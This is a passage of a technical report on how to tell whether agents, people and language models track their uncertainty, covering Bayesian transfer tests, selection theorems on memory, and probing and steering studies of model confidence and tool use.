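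These tests are fair only if the agent can find out how accurate the sounds are. A perfect reasoner that still believed the sounds were 85% accurate would also open a door at a lead of three. The experimenter can announce the new accuracy or let the agent hear practice sounds with the tiger in view.

An agent can also judge accuracy from how well the sounds agree. Suppose each game's sounds are either all 95% accurate or all 65% accurate, with equal probability, and the agent isn't told which. If it has heard three sounds, all from the left, the right door is safe with probability 0.96, and opening it would gain 6.0 points on average. If it has heard six from the left and three from the right, left still leads by three, but the disagreement suggests that the sounds are only 65% accurate. The right door is then safe with probability 0.87, and opening it would lose 4.5 points on average.

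A good player of this game therefore has to remember both the lead and the number of sounds it has heard. Koblinger and colleagues make a similar point about a popular model of human decisions, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough to act. The best decision in such tasks depends on both the accumulated evidence and the time spent collecting it.

### When a count is enough

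When every sound has the same known accuracy, the lead is a sufficient statistic. Each lead always corresponds to the same probability, so the counter and the belief state contain the same information. An agent that keeps this counter therefore tracks its uncertainty, as does a network that plays slot machines by counting wins and losses.

Agents that play the original game identically could still differ in how widely they can use the count. One might know only to open a door when the count reaches three. Another might also use the count to decide whether to swap its door for a lottery ticket, or open sooner when the tiger is less dangerous. A third might adjust when the accuracy of the sounds changes.

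A lookup table that maps histories to actions is the hardest simple rule to distinguish from uncertainty tracking, because it passes any test that resembles its training closely enough. An experimenter therefore has to observe what the agent does in a new situation before it can practice.

### Training the parts separately

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-optimal performance is a necessary but weak test of whether people use Bayes' rule. They describe a way of combining visual cues that performs almost optimally but barely resembles Bayesian calculation. They propose transfer as a stronger test, in which the experimenter trains the parts of a task separately, then combines them in a new way and checks whether the person gets it right without further learning.

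The tiger problem shows why this is demanding. These are the best leads for two kinds of sound and two penalties for opening the tiger's door.

| | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sounds 85% accurate | 3 | 2 |
| Sounds 65% accurate | 4 | 1 |

Suppose an agent has practiced every combination except the less accurate sounds with the high penalty. A table of learned responses has no entry for that case. An agent that looked for a pattern would notice that less accurate sounds lowered the lead by one when the penalty was 10, and might guess that they would also lower it by one, from 3 to 2, when the penalty is 100. The correct lead is 4, which an agent can work out on the first attempt if it knows how accurate the sounds are and what the penalty is.

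*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* describes a version of the test for people. Participants looked for a hidden octopus on a screen. One octopus stayed close to a favorite spot and another roamed more widely. Eight dots hinted at the octopus's location, and the hint was less reliable when the dots were more scattered. After 26 people had practiced with tight and medium clusters for 900 trials, the researchers introduced a much wider scatter. They still showed participants where the octopus had been, so participants could also have learned how to respond to the wider scatter from practice.

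For the roaming octopus, an ideal reasoner would give the middle of the dots a weight of 0.85 with the medium cluster and 0.58 with the wide one, where 1 means ignoring the favorite spot. Participants gave the widely scattered dots slightly less weight than the medium ones, but the difference could have been due to chance, and it did not grow with practice. The researchers then told another 12 people that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area and the other moved quite a bit, and this group gave the new dots significantly less weight. Both groups still relied on the dots far too much.

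A participant who makes only a small adjustment may still have transferred what they knew. If they believe the roaming octopus wanders twice as far as it does, Bayes' rule gives the dots weights of 0.96 and 0.85, a drop of 0.11 instead of the ideal 0.27. They would look like a poor Bayesian even if they applied the rule correctly, because their belief about the octopus was wrong.

That may not be what happened here, because when participants had no dots, their guesses were spread about as widely as the octopus's real positions. Another model explained much of the excess reliance on the dots. In that model, people track one source of uncertainty, their own error in using the dots, but neglect another, the chance that the middle of the dots is far from the octopus.

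The transfer score in Lin and colleagues' coin-in-the-pond experiment allows for such mistaken beliefs. When they repeated the experiment with 159 other people, typical scores were again about a half.

A second experiment tested whether it matters if the new evidence lies within the range people have practiced. One group learned with tight and wide splashes and then saw medium ones. Its median score was 0.85, not significantly different from a complete adjustment. Another group learned with tight and medium splashes and then saw wide ones, and its median score was 0.35. A repeat with new participants gave 0.84 and 0.40.

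Someone who understood how splashes relate to coins should do equally well in both cases. But the simpler models that Lin and colleagues tested also fit poorly. In one, people learn a straight-line relation between the scatter and their reliance on it, and in the other, they recall similar earlier trials. The Bayesian model fitted better than either, and the straight-line model predicted no adjustment to the wide splashes. The researchers suggest that people learn an approximation to Bayes' rule that works only in situations close to those they have experienced.

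The exact scores may be unreliable. People in the second experiment relied almost completely on the splashes, with typical weights of about 0.98, so the scores depend on very small differences. The researchers also had to exclude some participants with unrealistic scores.

Koblinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people almost optimally combined two sources of information they had never combined before. They give less weight to the classic experiments on combining information from two senses, because participants had been practicing that all their lives.

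### Using uncertainty without Bayes' rule

Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, tested separately whether people use uncertainty at all and whether they use it as Bayes' rule requires. Eleven people judged which of two categories a tilted shape came from and reported how confident they were. In one task, the tilts in both categories were centered on horizontal, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees in the first category and 12 degrees in the second.

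An ideal observer who sees the shape perfectly should choose the second category when the tilt is more than 5.2 degrees. If blur adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the boundary moves to 8.3 degrees. When a shape appears to tilt by 7 degrees, the observer should therefore choose the second category if the shape is clear and the first if it is blurred. An observer who keeps only a best guess of the tilt can't treat these two cases differently.

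Participants learned the categories from the clearest images. The researchers then tested them at six lower levels of clarity without telling them whether they were right, so the experiment was also a kind of transfer test. A model that ignored clarity fitted their answers very badly. The Bayesian model did better, but simple rules fitted best. These rules moved the category boundaries according to how clear the image was, without calculating the probability of either category. They beat the Bayesian model by more than 1,000 on a scale where a difference of 5 counts as very strong evidence.

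Letting the Bayesian observer hold mistaken beliefs about the categories or about its own blur only narrowed the gap. The researchers never told participants that "confidence" should mean the probability of being right, so the ratings might have measured something else. But a simple rule also did better than the Bayesian model on the category choices alone, although the two did about equally well in a later experiment that used only the task with the shared center.

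One kind of simple rule could still explain the results. The researchers made images less clear by lowering their contrast or making ellipses rounder, so participants could have responded to those visible features rather than to their own uncertainty. Without feedback, they could not have learned such a rule during the test, but they might have learned it earlier in everyday life.

Defenders of the view that people represent uncertainty often reply to results like these that people can represent uncertainty without acting optimally. Adler and Ma's results support this reply, since people who depart from Bayes' rule still respond differently to the same apparent tilt when it is less clear. An agent can also act optimally without representing uncertainty. The tiger counter, for example, is optimal at 85% accuracy but can't use its count when the accuracy changes.

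The reply needs limits, however, because a Bayesian model with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any behavior. Matsumori, Koike and Matsumoto (2018), in *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*, propose a version with two adjustable weights:

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H)^β × P(H)^α

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. Bayes' rule sets both weights, α and β, to 1. If α is below 1, the person gives too little weight to what they knew beforehand, and if β is above 1, they give too much weight to the new evidence.

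Their example is a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, but people tend to give answers such as 90%. If β is 1, that answer corresponds to an α of about 0.26. This fit alone explains nothing, because some value of α would fit almost any answer. But if the person does combine probabilities in this way, the same α should predict their answer when the disease is more common. For a disease that affects 1 person in 100, they should say about 97%. Someone who ignores how common the disease is and answers 90% out of habit would still say 90%.

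## What good performance proves about an agent's memory

Most of the tests so far put an agent in a new situation and record what it does. Some theorists instead ask what must be true of any agent that performs well, whatever rule it follows. If no agent could do well on a task without tracking its uncertainty, a good score on that task would prove that an agent tracks it.

### What is sufficient and what is necessary

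A belief state is sufficient for acting optimally, but an agent may need less, like the counter that solves the tiger problem. Kaelbling and colleagues derive such a counter from the belief-state solution as a "plan graph", in which each node gives an action and each sound leads to another node. An agent that follows the graph has to remember only its current node. For some other problems, no finite graph is enough.

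Proving what an agent needs is harder. Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem" is a well-known attempt. People often summarize it as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that, under strong assumptions, the theorem establishes only that a certain kind of successful agent doesn't act at random. An agent that did the same thing in every state could meet that standard.

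Researchers call newer results of this kind selection theorems. GreaterWrong's *Selection Theorems* defines them as results about which kinds of agents a broad class of environments selects for.

### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can pursue many different goals in an environment it observes completely, its choices reveal how the environment works. Suppose a robot is familiar with a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. Before pushing it 20 times, the robot must choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most *k* times or more than *k* times.

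When *k* is 5, the robot should choose "more than 5", which has a 58% chance of happening. When *k* is 6, it should choose "at most 6", which has a 61% chance. An experimenter who sees the robot switch at 6 can divide 6 by 20 to recover the probability of 0.3, although the robot never stated a probability.

The method works for any agent whose success rate stays within a fixed fraction of the best possible, and it becomes more accurate as the goals get longer. Richens and colleagues tested it in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, and it recovered the probabilities well on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that no similar method can work for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

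This result doesn't directly show whether an agent tracks its uncertainty about hidden states. The robot's 0.3 is a fixed fact about the door that the robot could have learned long before the task, whereas a belief state has to change during the task as evidence comes in. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about hidden states when it can observe only part of its environment.

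*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything. Its goals still depend on what really happens, so the robot succeeds if the door opens more than five times, whether or not it can see the door. After its first choice, an optimal agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts, ignoring everything it observes. It must know the fixed probabilities but doesn't need to remember any evidence. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world.

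### From regret to wrong bets

To address the case that Richens and colleagues left open, Nayebi tests agents with bets on what they will observe. The experimenter names a sequence of actions and an event, such as "listen twice and hear the tiger on the left both times". The agent bets for or against the event, the actions are carried out, and the agent wins if its bet was correct. The bet doesn't affect the environment.

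Nayebi measures performance by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable, here as a fraction of the best chance of winning. Let *m* be the distance between the event's true probability and one half. The right bet wins with probability ½ + m and the wrong one with probability ½ − m. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability *w* therefore lowers its chance of winning by 2mw. Dividing by the best chance of winning, ½ + m, gives

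regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the event has a probability of 0.8, *m* is 0.3 and the fraction is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An agent with a regret of 0.03 must then be making the wrong bet 4% of the time. The same regret allows very different numbers of wrong bets for other probabilities:

| True probability of the event | Wrong bets at a regret of 0.03 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 76.5% |
| 0.6 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 4% |
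| 0.99 | 3% |

Low regret is weak evidence about an agent's memory when two outcomes are almost equally likely, because betting on the less likely one hardly lowers the agent's chance of winning. When one outcome is much more likely, an agent with low regret must usually bet on it.

The result also holds for average performance, so the agent doesn't have to do well on every bet. Suppose its average regret over many situations and bets is 0.03, and in half of these cases the true probability differs from 0.5 by at least 0.3. The agent can then be wrong in at most 8% of those cases. Nayebi also requires each answer to be clearly right reasonably often. Otherwise an agent could do well by always betting the same way, much as a constant policy can satisfy the good regulator theorem.

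### When an agent can't afford to forget

Suppose one agent has heard the tiger five times on the left and then once on the right, and another has heard it six times on the right. Their latest observation is the same, but they should bet confidently on opposite sides. If their memories are also the same, they will bet the same way, and at least one will do badly.

Nayebi calculates how badly an agent must perform if its memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets. Suppose an event has a probability of at least 0.8 after one history and at most 0.2 after the other. An agent that merges them bets on the event equally often after both, so on average it makes the wrong bet half the time. Each wrong bet has a regret of at least 0.75, so the agent's average regret is at least 0.375. If an agent's average regret over all the pairs of histories and bets in an evaluation is 0.03, it can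 be merging histories that call for such opposite bets in at most 8% of cases.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for ordinary actions. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in each.

They illustrate this with a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is up or down, but not whether its up and down controls are swapped. It can find out by trying one. Agents with memory reached the goal in 75% to 88% of trials on average, compared with 19% for an agent without memory. When the agents first arrived at the fork, probes of their internal activity could not be used to determine whether the controls were swapped. When agents with memory returned after trying one arm, the probes were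 correct at least 97% of the time.

The experiment doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because the theorem compares the agent with one that already knows how the controls work. No agent can match that performance on its first visit to the fork, before it has any evidence. The theorem therefore applies to how an agent uses evidence it already has, but the agent's first move at the fork is partly meant to gather that evidence.

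Both results also fail to show that an agent tracks its uncertainty. An agent at the fork needs to remember only "swapped" or "normal", and the agents listening for the tiger need to remember only "left" or "right". A memory that stores only a best guess can distinguish these histories.

### Perfect bets from a best guess

Nayebi also proves that even perfect bets of this kind may reveal only which outcome an agent should consider likelier. Imagine a lamp that glows white and then turns either green or red forever, whatever the agent does. In one environment it turns green with probability 0.6, and in another with probability 0.99. Every possible bet on what the lamp will do, however complicated, comes down to one of four:

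| Bet | Chance in the first environment | Chance in the second environment | Best answer in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It will turn green | 0.6 | 0.99 | Yes |
| It will turn red | 0.4 | 0.01 | No |
| It will turn green or red | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| It will turn neither color | 0 | 0 | No |

An optimal agent gives the same answers in both environments, although it should be much less certain in the first. An experimenter who saw every answer couldn't tell which environment the agent was in.

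The same example can be set in a single environment. Suppose an earlier signal tells the agent whether the chance of green is 0.6 or 0.99. The agent could remember only "green" and still make the best bet every time, so even a perfect score on these bets could not prove that it tracks its uncertainty.

The robot's either-or choices revealed a probability because each push of the door was a new, independent attempt. A lamp that has turned green stays green, so watching it 20 times provides no more information than watching it once. Many hidden states are fixed in the same way, such as the tiger's location, which doesn't change however often the agent listens.

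According to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing memory systems for language-model agents turn uncertain observations into definite conclusions and discard the uncertainty. Such a system might store the same note, "the user prefers aisle seats", after one booking or thirty. An agent could use the note to choose a seat equally well in both cases, but not to decide whether to check with the user before buying an expensive ticket that can't be changed.

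### Varying the odds

The lottery swaps described earlier, in which an agent can exchange its bet for a ticket with a known chance of winning, solve this problem. Nayebi uses *K* evenly spaced lotteries. With ten, their chances of winning are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The experimenter estimates the event's probability from the share of lotteries that the agent turns down. An agent at 0.6 turns down the six lotteries from 5% to 55%, which gives an estimate of 0.6. An agent at 0.999999 turns down all ten, which gives 1. Nayebi proves that the average squared error of these estimates is limited by the agent's regret:

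mean squared error ≤ 2 × average regret + 1 / (4K²)

The last term reflects the gaps between the lotteries, and the first term comes from the agent's mistakes. A mistake lowers the agent's chance of winning only slightly when the lottery is nearly as good as the bet. If an agent should switch to the lottery at 0.6 but waits until 0.7, it chooses wrongly for a tenth of all possible lotteries. This lowers its chance of winning by an average of 0.05 in those cases, or 0.005 overall. Twice that is 0.01, the square of its 0.1 error.

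| Number of lotteries | Average regret | Largest possible typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The typical error here is the square root of the mean squared error. With a single lottery, which has a 50% chance of winning, the choices again show only which outcome is more likely. With ten lotteries, even a regret of 0.01 matters more than the gaps, so adding more hardly helps. These limits are also averages over situations and events, so a typical error of 0.15 allows an error of 0.4 in about one case in seven. An error of 0.4 is about the difference between the agent that has heard one faint clue and the one that has heard ten clear ones.

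The lotteries let us prove more about memory. Nayebi states the memory theorem for even-odds bets, but the same argument works with the lotteries. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after one faint clue as after ten clear ones, and it can swap its bet on the left door for a lottery with an 80% chance of winning. Because its memory is the same, it is equally likely to swap in both cases. If it always swaps, its regret is 0 after the faint clue and 0.2 after the clear ones. If it never swaps, its regret is 0.25 after the faint clue and 0 after the clear ones. However often it swaps, its average regret over the two cases is at least 0.1.

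If an agent does well across many such lotteries, its memory must therefore vary with the strength of its evidence, even when its best guess stays the same. Its choices also depend on this variation. Such an agent tracks uncertainty by this report's definition, at least for decisions like those in the test.

### Bets are not looks

Varying the lottery's chance of winning resembles varying the price of a look. If a correct guess is worth 1, an agent that buys a perfect answer for 0.2 ends up with 0.8, the average value of a lottery with an 80% chance of winning. An agent that cares only about its average payoff should therefore give up its own guess for the answer exactly when it would give it up for the lottery, so in this special case the same mathematics applies to the prices it will pay.

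But Nayebi's theorems concern only an agent's bets. The experimenter prescribes the actions that follow each bet, so the agent never decides whether to gather information. An agent could make every bet perfectly and still never listen for the tiger, like the planning programs that assume their uncertainty will never change.

The reasoning about merged histories also applies to some decisions about whether to look. In the single tiger game, suppose an agent has just heard a sound from the right, and sounds from the right now outnumber sounds from the left by either one or three. The left door is the best guess in both cases, but the agent should listen again at a lead of one and open the door at a lead of three. If its memory is the same in both cases, it must sometimes make a mistake. Compared with optimal play, opening the door at a lead of one lowers its expected reward by 12.7 points,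 and listening once more at a lead of three lowers it by 0.8 points.

An agent betting at even odds on the tiger's location would not need to distinguish these histories. Good choices between looking and acting can therefore prove more about its memory than good choices between two doors. But an agent that remembers only a count of the sounds can still choose well between looking and acting.

### What the theorems leave open

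The theorems show the least an agent's memory must distinguish, but they don't specify its form. Any of a belief state, a count, a complete record of the evidence or a table mapping histories to actions could be enough. In the fork experiment, an agent with a record of its last few steps did at least as well as agents with recurrent memories.

Nayebi proves that two agents with almost no regret must sort histories into the same groups if neither makes unnecessary distinctions. Even then, they can label the groups differently. Trained networks may also store much more than they need, as Mikulik and colleagues suspected theirs did.

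Richens and colleagues similarly say that their theorem doesn't establish whether an agent uses its world model to plan. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an earlier theorem on recovering causal models shows that an agent's competent responses imply such a model, but doesn't establish how, or even whether, the agent represents it internally.

The theorems also don't establish that one internal variable guides many decisions. Nayebi proves that if an evaluation contains several kinds of bet, an agent with low regret must preserve the distinctions that each kind requires. The agent could do this with one record of its uncertainty or with a separate record for each kind of bet. An agent with separate records might pass every test in the evaluation and then fail at a new kind of decision that requires the same information.

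To apply the theorems, researchers must know the best possible performance. They can calculate it for slot machines and simulated tigers, but rarely for a monkey searching for food or a language model answering questions about history. Poor performance is also hard to interpret. An agent that turns down good lotteries may have the wrong probabilities, plan badly or not care about the prize. *Math for AI safety* notes that the same behavior can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals.

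Finally, an agent doesn't need to remember distinctions that its tasks never test. If every bet is about where the tiger is, an agent with a perfect score may have no record of whether the tiger is asleep, or of how uncertain it should be about that.

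## Decoding the agent's memory and changing it

The theorems limit what a successful agent can forget, but they don't show where or how it stores what it remembers. Researchers with access to an agent's internals can investigate this by decoding its memory or changing it.

### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent's memory contains the probability that the left door is safe. They run the agent through thousands of histories and save its memory after each one as a list of numbers. They also use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the door is safe given each history. They then fit a probe that predicts this probability from the saved numbers. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a fixed weight and add the results. Finally, the researchers test the probe on histories they did not use to fit it.

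If the probe predicts well, the memory contains the information in a form simple enough for the probe to extract, although the agent may never use it.

A probe can also score well even when the memory contains only a best guess. Suppose the probability that the left door is safe takes the values 0.99, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.01 equally often. If the memory holds only "left" or "right", the probe can predict 0.795 whenever the left door is the better bet and 0.205 otherwise, which accounts for 70% of the variation in the probability. To show that the memory also distinguishes 0.99 from 0.6, researchers have to test the probe on histories with the same best guess.

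Some researchers also use "probing" to mean questioning an agent in words. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) adds yes-or-no questions to the record of what an agent has done and seen, and infers the agent's beliefs from its answers. These answers are also actions, and the agent may work them out from the record only when asked, so they don't show what guided its earlier choices.

### Belief probes in trained agents

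Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate how much reward each action would bring. The tasks were mazes in which an early sign shows which way to turn at the end, and hikes across hilly terrain with noisy position readings. They tracked how much knowing a network's memory would reduce uncertainty about the correct belief state, a quantity called mutual information. This quantity rose as the networks learned, and the types of network that reached higher values also earned more reward.

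The mutual information fell during training for variables that did not matter to the task. A network that recorded everything, as Mikulik and colleagues suspected their untrained networks did, would have kept those variables too. Training seems to have made the networks' memory more selective, although this still doesn't prove that the networks use what remains.

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained networks on a task that mice had done. On 90% of trials, a drink arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after an odor, and on the other 10% it never comes. The chance that a drink is on its way therefore starts at 0.9. If nothing has come, the chance falls to 0.82 by the time half of the drinks would have arrived, and to 0.47 by the time 90% would have arrived.

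The networks learned only to predict future reward, a single number, but a linear probe of their memory explained 67% of the variation in a 25-entry belief state, compared with 41% before the networks were trained. In a version of the task where the drink always came, the figures were 61% and 38%. Changing a network's size changed how closely its memory resembled the belief state but not how well it predicted reward, so the task did not require a belief-like memory. The networks also had no way to find out more about the drink, so the experiment can't show a link between the decoded beliefs and information-seeking.

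Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, trained neural network agents to watch a cloud of dots, some drifting together and the rest moving at random. At each step an agent could answer "left", answer "right" or keep watching. Later rewards counted for less, which gave the agent a reason to answer sooner. The agents answered faster when the motion was clear, and about 73% of the units in their recurrent layer built up activity at a rate that depended on how clear the motion was.

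The researchers also trained a probe to predict the agent's eventual answer from its memory at each step. The predicted answer sometimes changed before the agent answered, more often on hard trials, and these changes corrected mistakes more often than they caused them. The agents therefore seem to keep something like the running score that solves the tiger problem. However, a probe trained on answers may measure how close the agent is to answering, not how likely it is to be right. These can differ because the agents seemed to need less evidence to answer as time went on.

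Engineers can also build in a record of uncertainty. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes agents that collect noisy evidence and decide when to stop and guess, without being told how noisy the evidence is. One agent's memory holds a running average and a running measure of uncertainty, while another's holds an ordinary learned summary. The agent with the ordinary summary did best overall, though the separate measure of uncertainty helped slightly when the noise was worst. Evidently, an agent can stop at sensible times without engineers setting aside part of its memory for uncertainty.

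### A probe for when a model needs a tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to study when language models call tools. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 kinds of task. Some test arithmetic, some factual knowledge, and others whether a model can follow a long procedure, such as a computer program, without losing track. Each kind has easy, medium and hard versions. One easy question asks for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask about an invented place that only the tool's documents describe.

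The researchers had six models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families attempt tasks without tools and recorded which ones each model failed. They saved each model's memory at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything, and trained a linear probe to predict failure from it. For the main results, they trained the probes on 900 tasks and tested them on 2,250 others.

They measured the probes' accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that the model fails than to one it solves. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The six probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96.

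The models themselves were much less selective about when to use tools. Without instructions to save calls, they averaged roughly one to two calls per task. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of them without tools. Qwen3-1.7B's 864 calls on the same tasks are easier to justify, because it could solve only 37% of them without tools.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. The extra tool calls are weak evidence for this because, as in Zeng and colleagues' study of tool overuse, the models faced no penalty for making them. The models' behavior when the instructions described tools as expensive is a fairer test. The table shows the average changes for the six models, compared with no such instruction.

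| | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model told that tools are expensive: calls per task | −0.55 | −0.47 | −0.35 |
| Model told that tools are expensive: accuracy (points) | −6.3 | −7.9 | −11.1 |
| Probe guides the model: calls per task | −0.66 | −0.54 | −0.24 |
| Probe guides the model: accuracy (points) | −1.1 | −3.4 | −0.8 |

The models cut more calls on easy tasks than on hard ones, so their choices depended at least partly on difficulty, but they lost a lot of accuracy. To let the probe guide a model, the researchers began the model's response with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut slightly more calls overall and reduced accuracy much less.

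The models' memory therefore contains information that could improve their decisions. But the probe learned from 900 results that the models were never given, and without them a model may be unable to identify which patterns in its memory go with failure. However, probes trained on only 90 tasks still scored between 0.81 and 0.89.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar gap in agents that write down their beliefs as they search for a hidden target.

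### The model's limits or the task's difficulty

A probe might predict failure from how hard a task looks, without detecting anything specific to the model. Multiplying numbers in the trillions looks hard to anyone. If the When2Tool probes had detected only whether a task was easy, medium or hard, they would have scored 0.5 among tasks of the same level. They scored 0.86 to 0.96 among easy tasks, 0.83 to 0.91 among medium ones and 0.88 to 0.96 among hard ones.

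But each level of the main test mixes 15 kinds of task. Suppose a model fails 90% of tasks of some kinds at one level and 10% of tasks of the other kinds, with the same number of tasks in each group. A probe that detected only the kind of task would score 0.90. The results within levels could therefore come from probes that had learned which kinds of task a model tends to fail.

Sun and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones and used it to guide Qwen3-4B. At one setting, the model reached 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task using this probe, and 84.8% with 0.456 calls using the probe trained on the model's failures. Neither probe was better at every setting. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown their probe to be independent of visible signs of difficulty.

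Without retraining, the When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B scored 0.67 to 0.80 on six sets of ordinary search questions. Probes trained on those questions scored 0.64 to 0.84, so the original probe transferred fairly well, but failure was harder to predict on these questions.

A stricter control would give a classifier only the text of the task. Singh and colleagues used a similar control in their tests of introspection, with only the numbers that represent words before a model's first layer processes them. Researchers could also try to predict one model's failures from another model's memory. If this worked as well as using the model's own memory, the probe would be measuring how difficult tasks are in general rather than the limits of a particular model.

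### Steering a model's confidence

Researchers can test whether a model uses its confidence by changing that confidence and seeing whether the model's decisions change. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) reports a four-phase experiment that did this.

In the first phase, four models answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen answer, corrected for overconfidence using other questions. The models could not yet abstain, so a tendency to abstain could not have affected this measure.

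In the second phase, the models could choose a fifth option if they saw no clearly correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. It had answered 64% of all the questions correctly in the first phase, and was right on 69% of those it chose to answer in the second. The researchers' simplest formula for its choices is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(4.87C − 2.75))

where C is its confidence in the first phase. The chance of abstaining falls from 78% when C is 0.3 to 16% when C is 0.9.

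GPT-4o might have abstained just on questions that are usually hard for it. To test this, the researchers measured how often it answered each question correctly in 20 runs with the answers in different orders. Once they had accounted for its confidence, this measure barely improved their predictions of when it abstained, and the topic and wording of the question helped only a little. For Gemma 3 27B, however, difficulty still helped predict abstention after they accounted for confidence. The Delegate Game had no comparable measure of how often a model could answer each question.

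They ran the third phase, the intervention, on Gemma because they had access to its internal activity. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They averaged the model's memory at the end of the prompt for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result was a steering direction, which they added to the model's memory to raise its confidence or subtracted to lower it.

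| | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest push toward low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| No push | About 28% | Not reported |
| Strongest push toward high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

The accuracy figures suggest that steering did not make the model abstain at random. When the researchers steered it toward low confidence, it still answered a third of the questions, and its accuracy on those was somewhat higher than when they steered it to answer nearly everything.

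The main objection is that the steering direction may partly represent abstaining itself. The two groups came from ranking questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus the probability it gave to abstaining, so they differed in both. Confidence averaged 0.64 in the high-confidence group and 0.29 in the low-confidence group, while the probability of abstaining averaged 0.12 and 0.27. Adding or subtracting the direction could therefore change how often the model abstains without changing how uncertain it is about the answer.

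Kumaran and colleagues address this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate step. They attribute 67% of the effect of steering to a shift of probability between abstaining and the best real answer, and another 26% to a change in how often the model abstained at a given level of confidence. They conclude that steering works mainly by changing the model's confidence rather than the rule for using it.

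This answers only part of the objection. The probabilities of the five options add up to 1, so a greater tendency to abstain lowers the probabilities of the four real answers. Without steering, Gemma gave its best answer an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining 0.25. If steering only doubled the weight on abstaining, these would become 0.30 and 0.40. The model would then abstain, and the analysis would record a large shift in confidence, even though the best answer would still have 49% of the four answers' combined probability.

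The groups also differed in their confidence among the real answers. The best answer had about 73% of the probability given to real answers in the high-confidence group and 40% in the low-confidence group. The steering direction therefore probably represents both uncertainty and abstaining. Steering the model with the abstention option removed would help separate the two. If the direction represents uncertainty, steering toward low confidence should spread the probability more evenly among the four real answers.

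In the fourth phase, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%, and otherwise to ask an expert model for advice. The models never received any advice. GPT-4o's choices depended about equally on the threshold and on its confidence from the first phase. It was also very cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it asked for advice half the time at a threshold of 46%.

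This is good evidence that GPT-4o used its confidence flexibly, because it combined that confidence with a threshold that changed. Gemma, however, barely responded to the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain most at the highest threshold.

The models' stated confidence also predicted when they abstained, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities of their answers. Just before Gemma answered, linear probes on its memory explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the probability-based measure. At the end of the question, before Gemma had read the possible answers, the probes explained almost none of either, so the information they detected did not come from the question's topic or wording alone.

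### When steering changes the wrong thing

Steering can change an agent's decisions even when its effects are not limited to the intended part of memory. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered models that had to choose whether to call a tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or decline. They used a probe to detect likely mistakes and added a direction intended to correct them.

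In Phi-3.5-mini, this produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. But the probe had also flagged 93 decisions that were already correct, and steering made 52 of them wrong. In Qwen3-8B, the researchers targeted 87 cases in which the model called a tool when it should have declined. Steering stopped the call in 52 of these cases, but in 14 of the 52 the model took another wrong action instead.

Li and Li also compared their directions with 59 random ones of the same strength in each of three models. None of the random directions did as well, so the effect did not come from merely disturbing the models. They found that the probe worked about equally well in several middle layers, although the effect of steering dropped sharply across them. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model uses information in the same layer where they can decode it.

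### Swapping certainty between two histories

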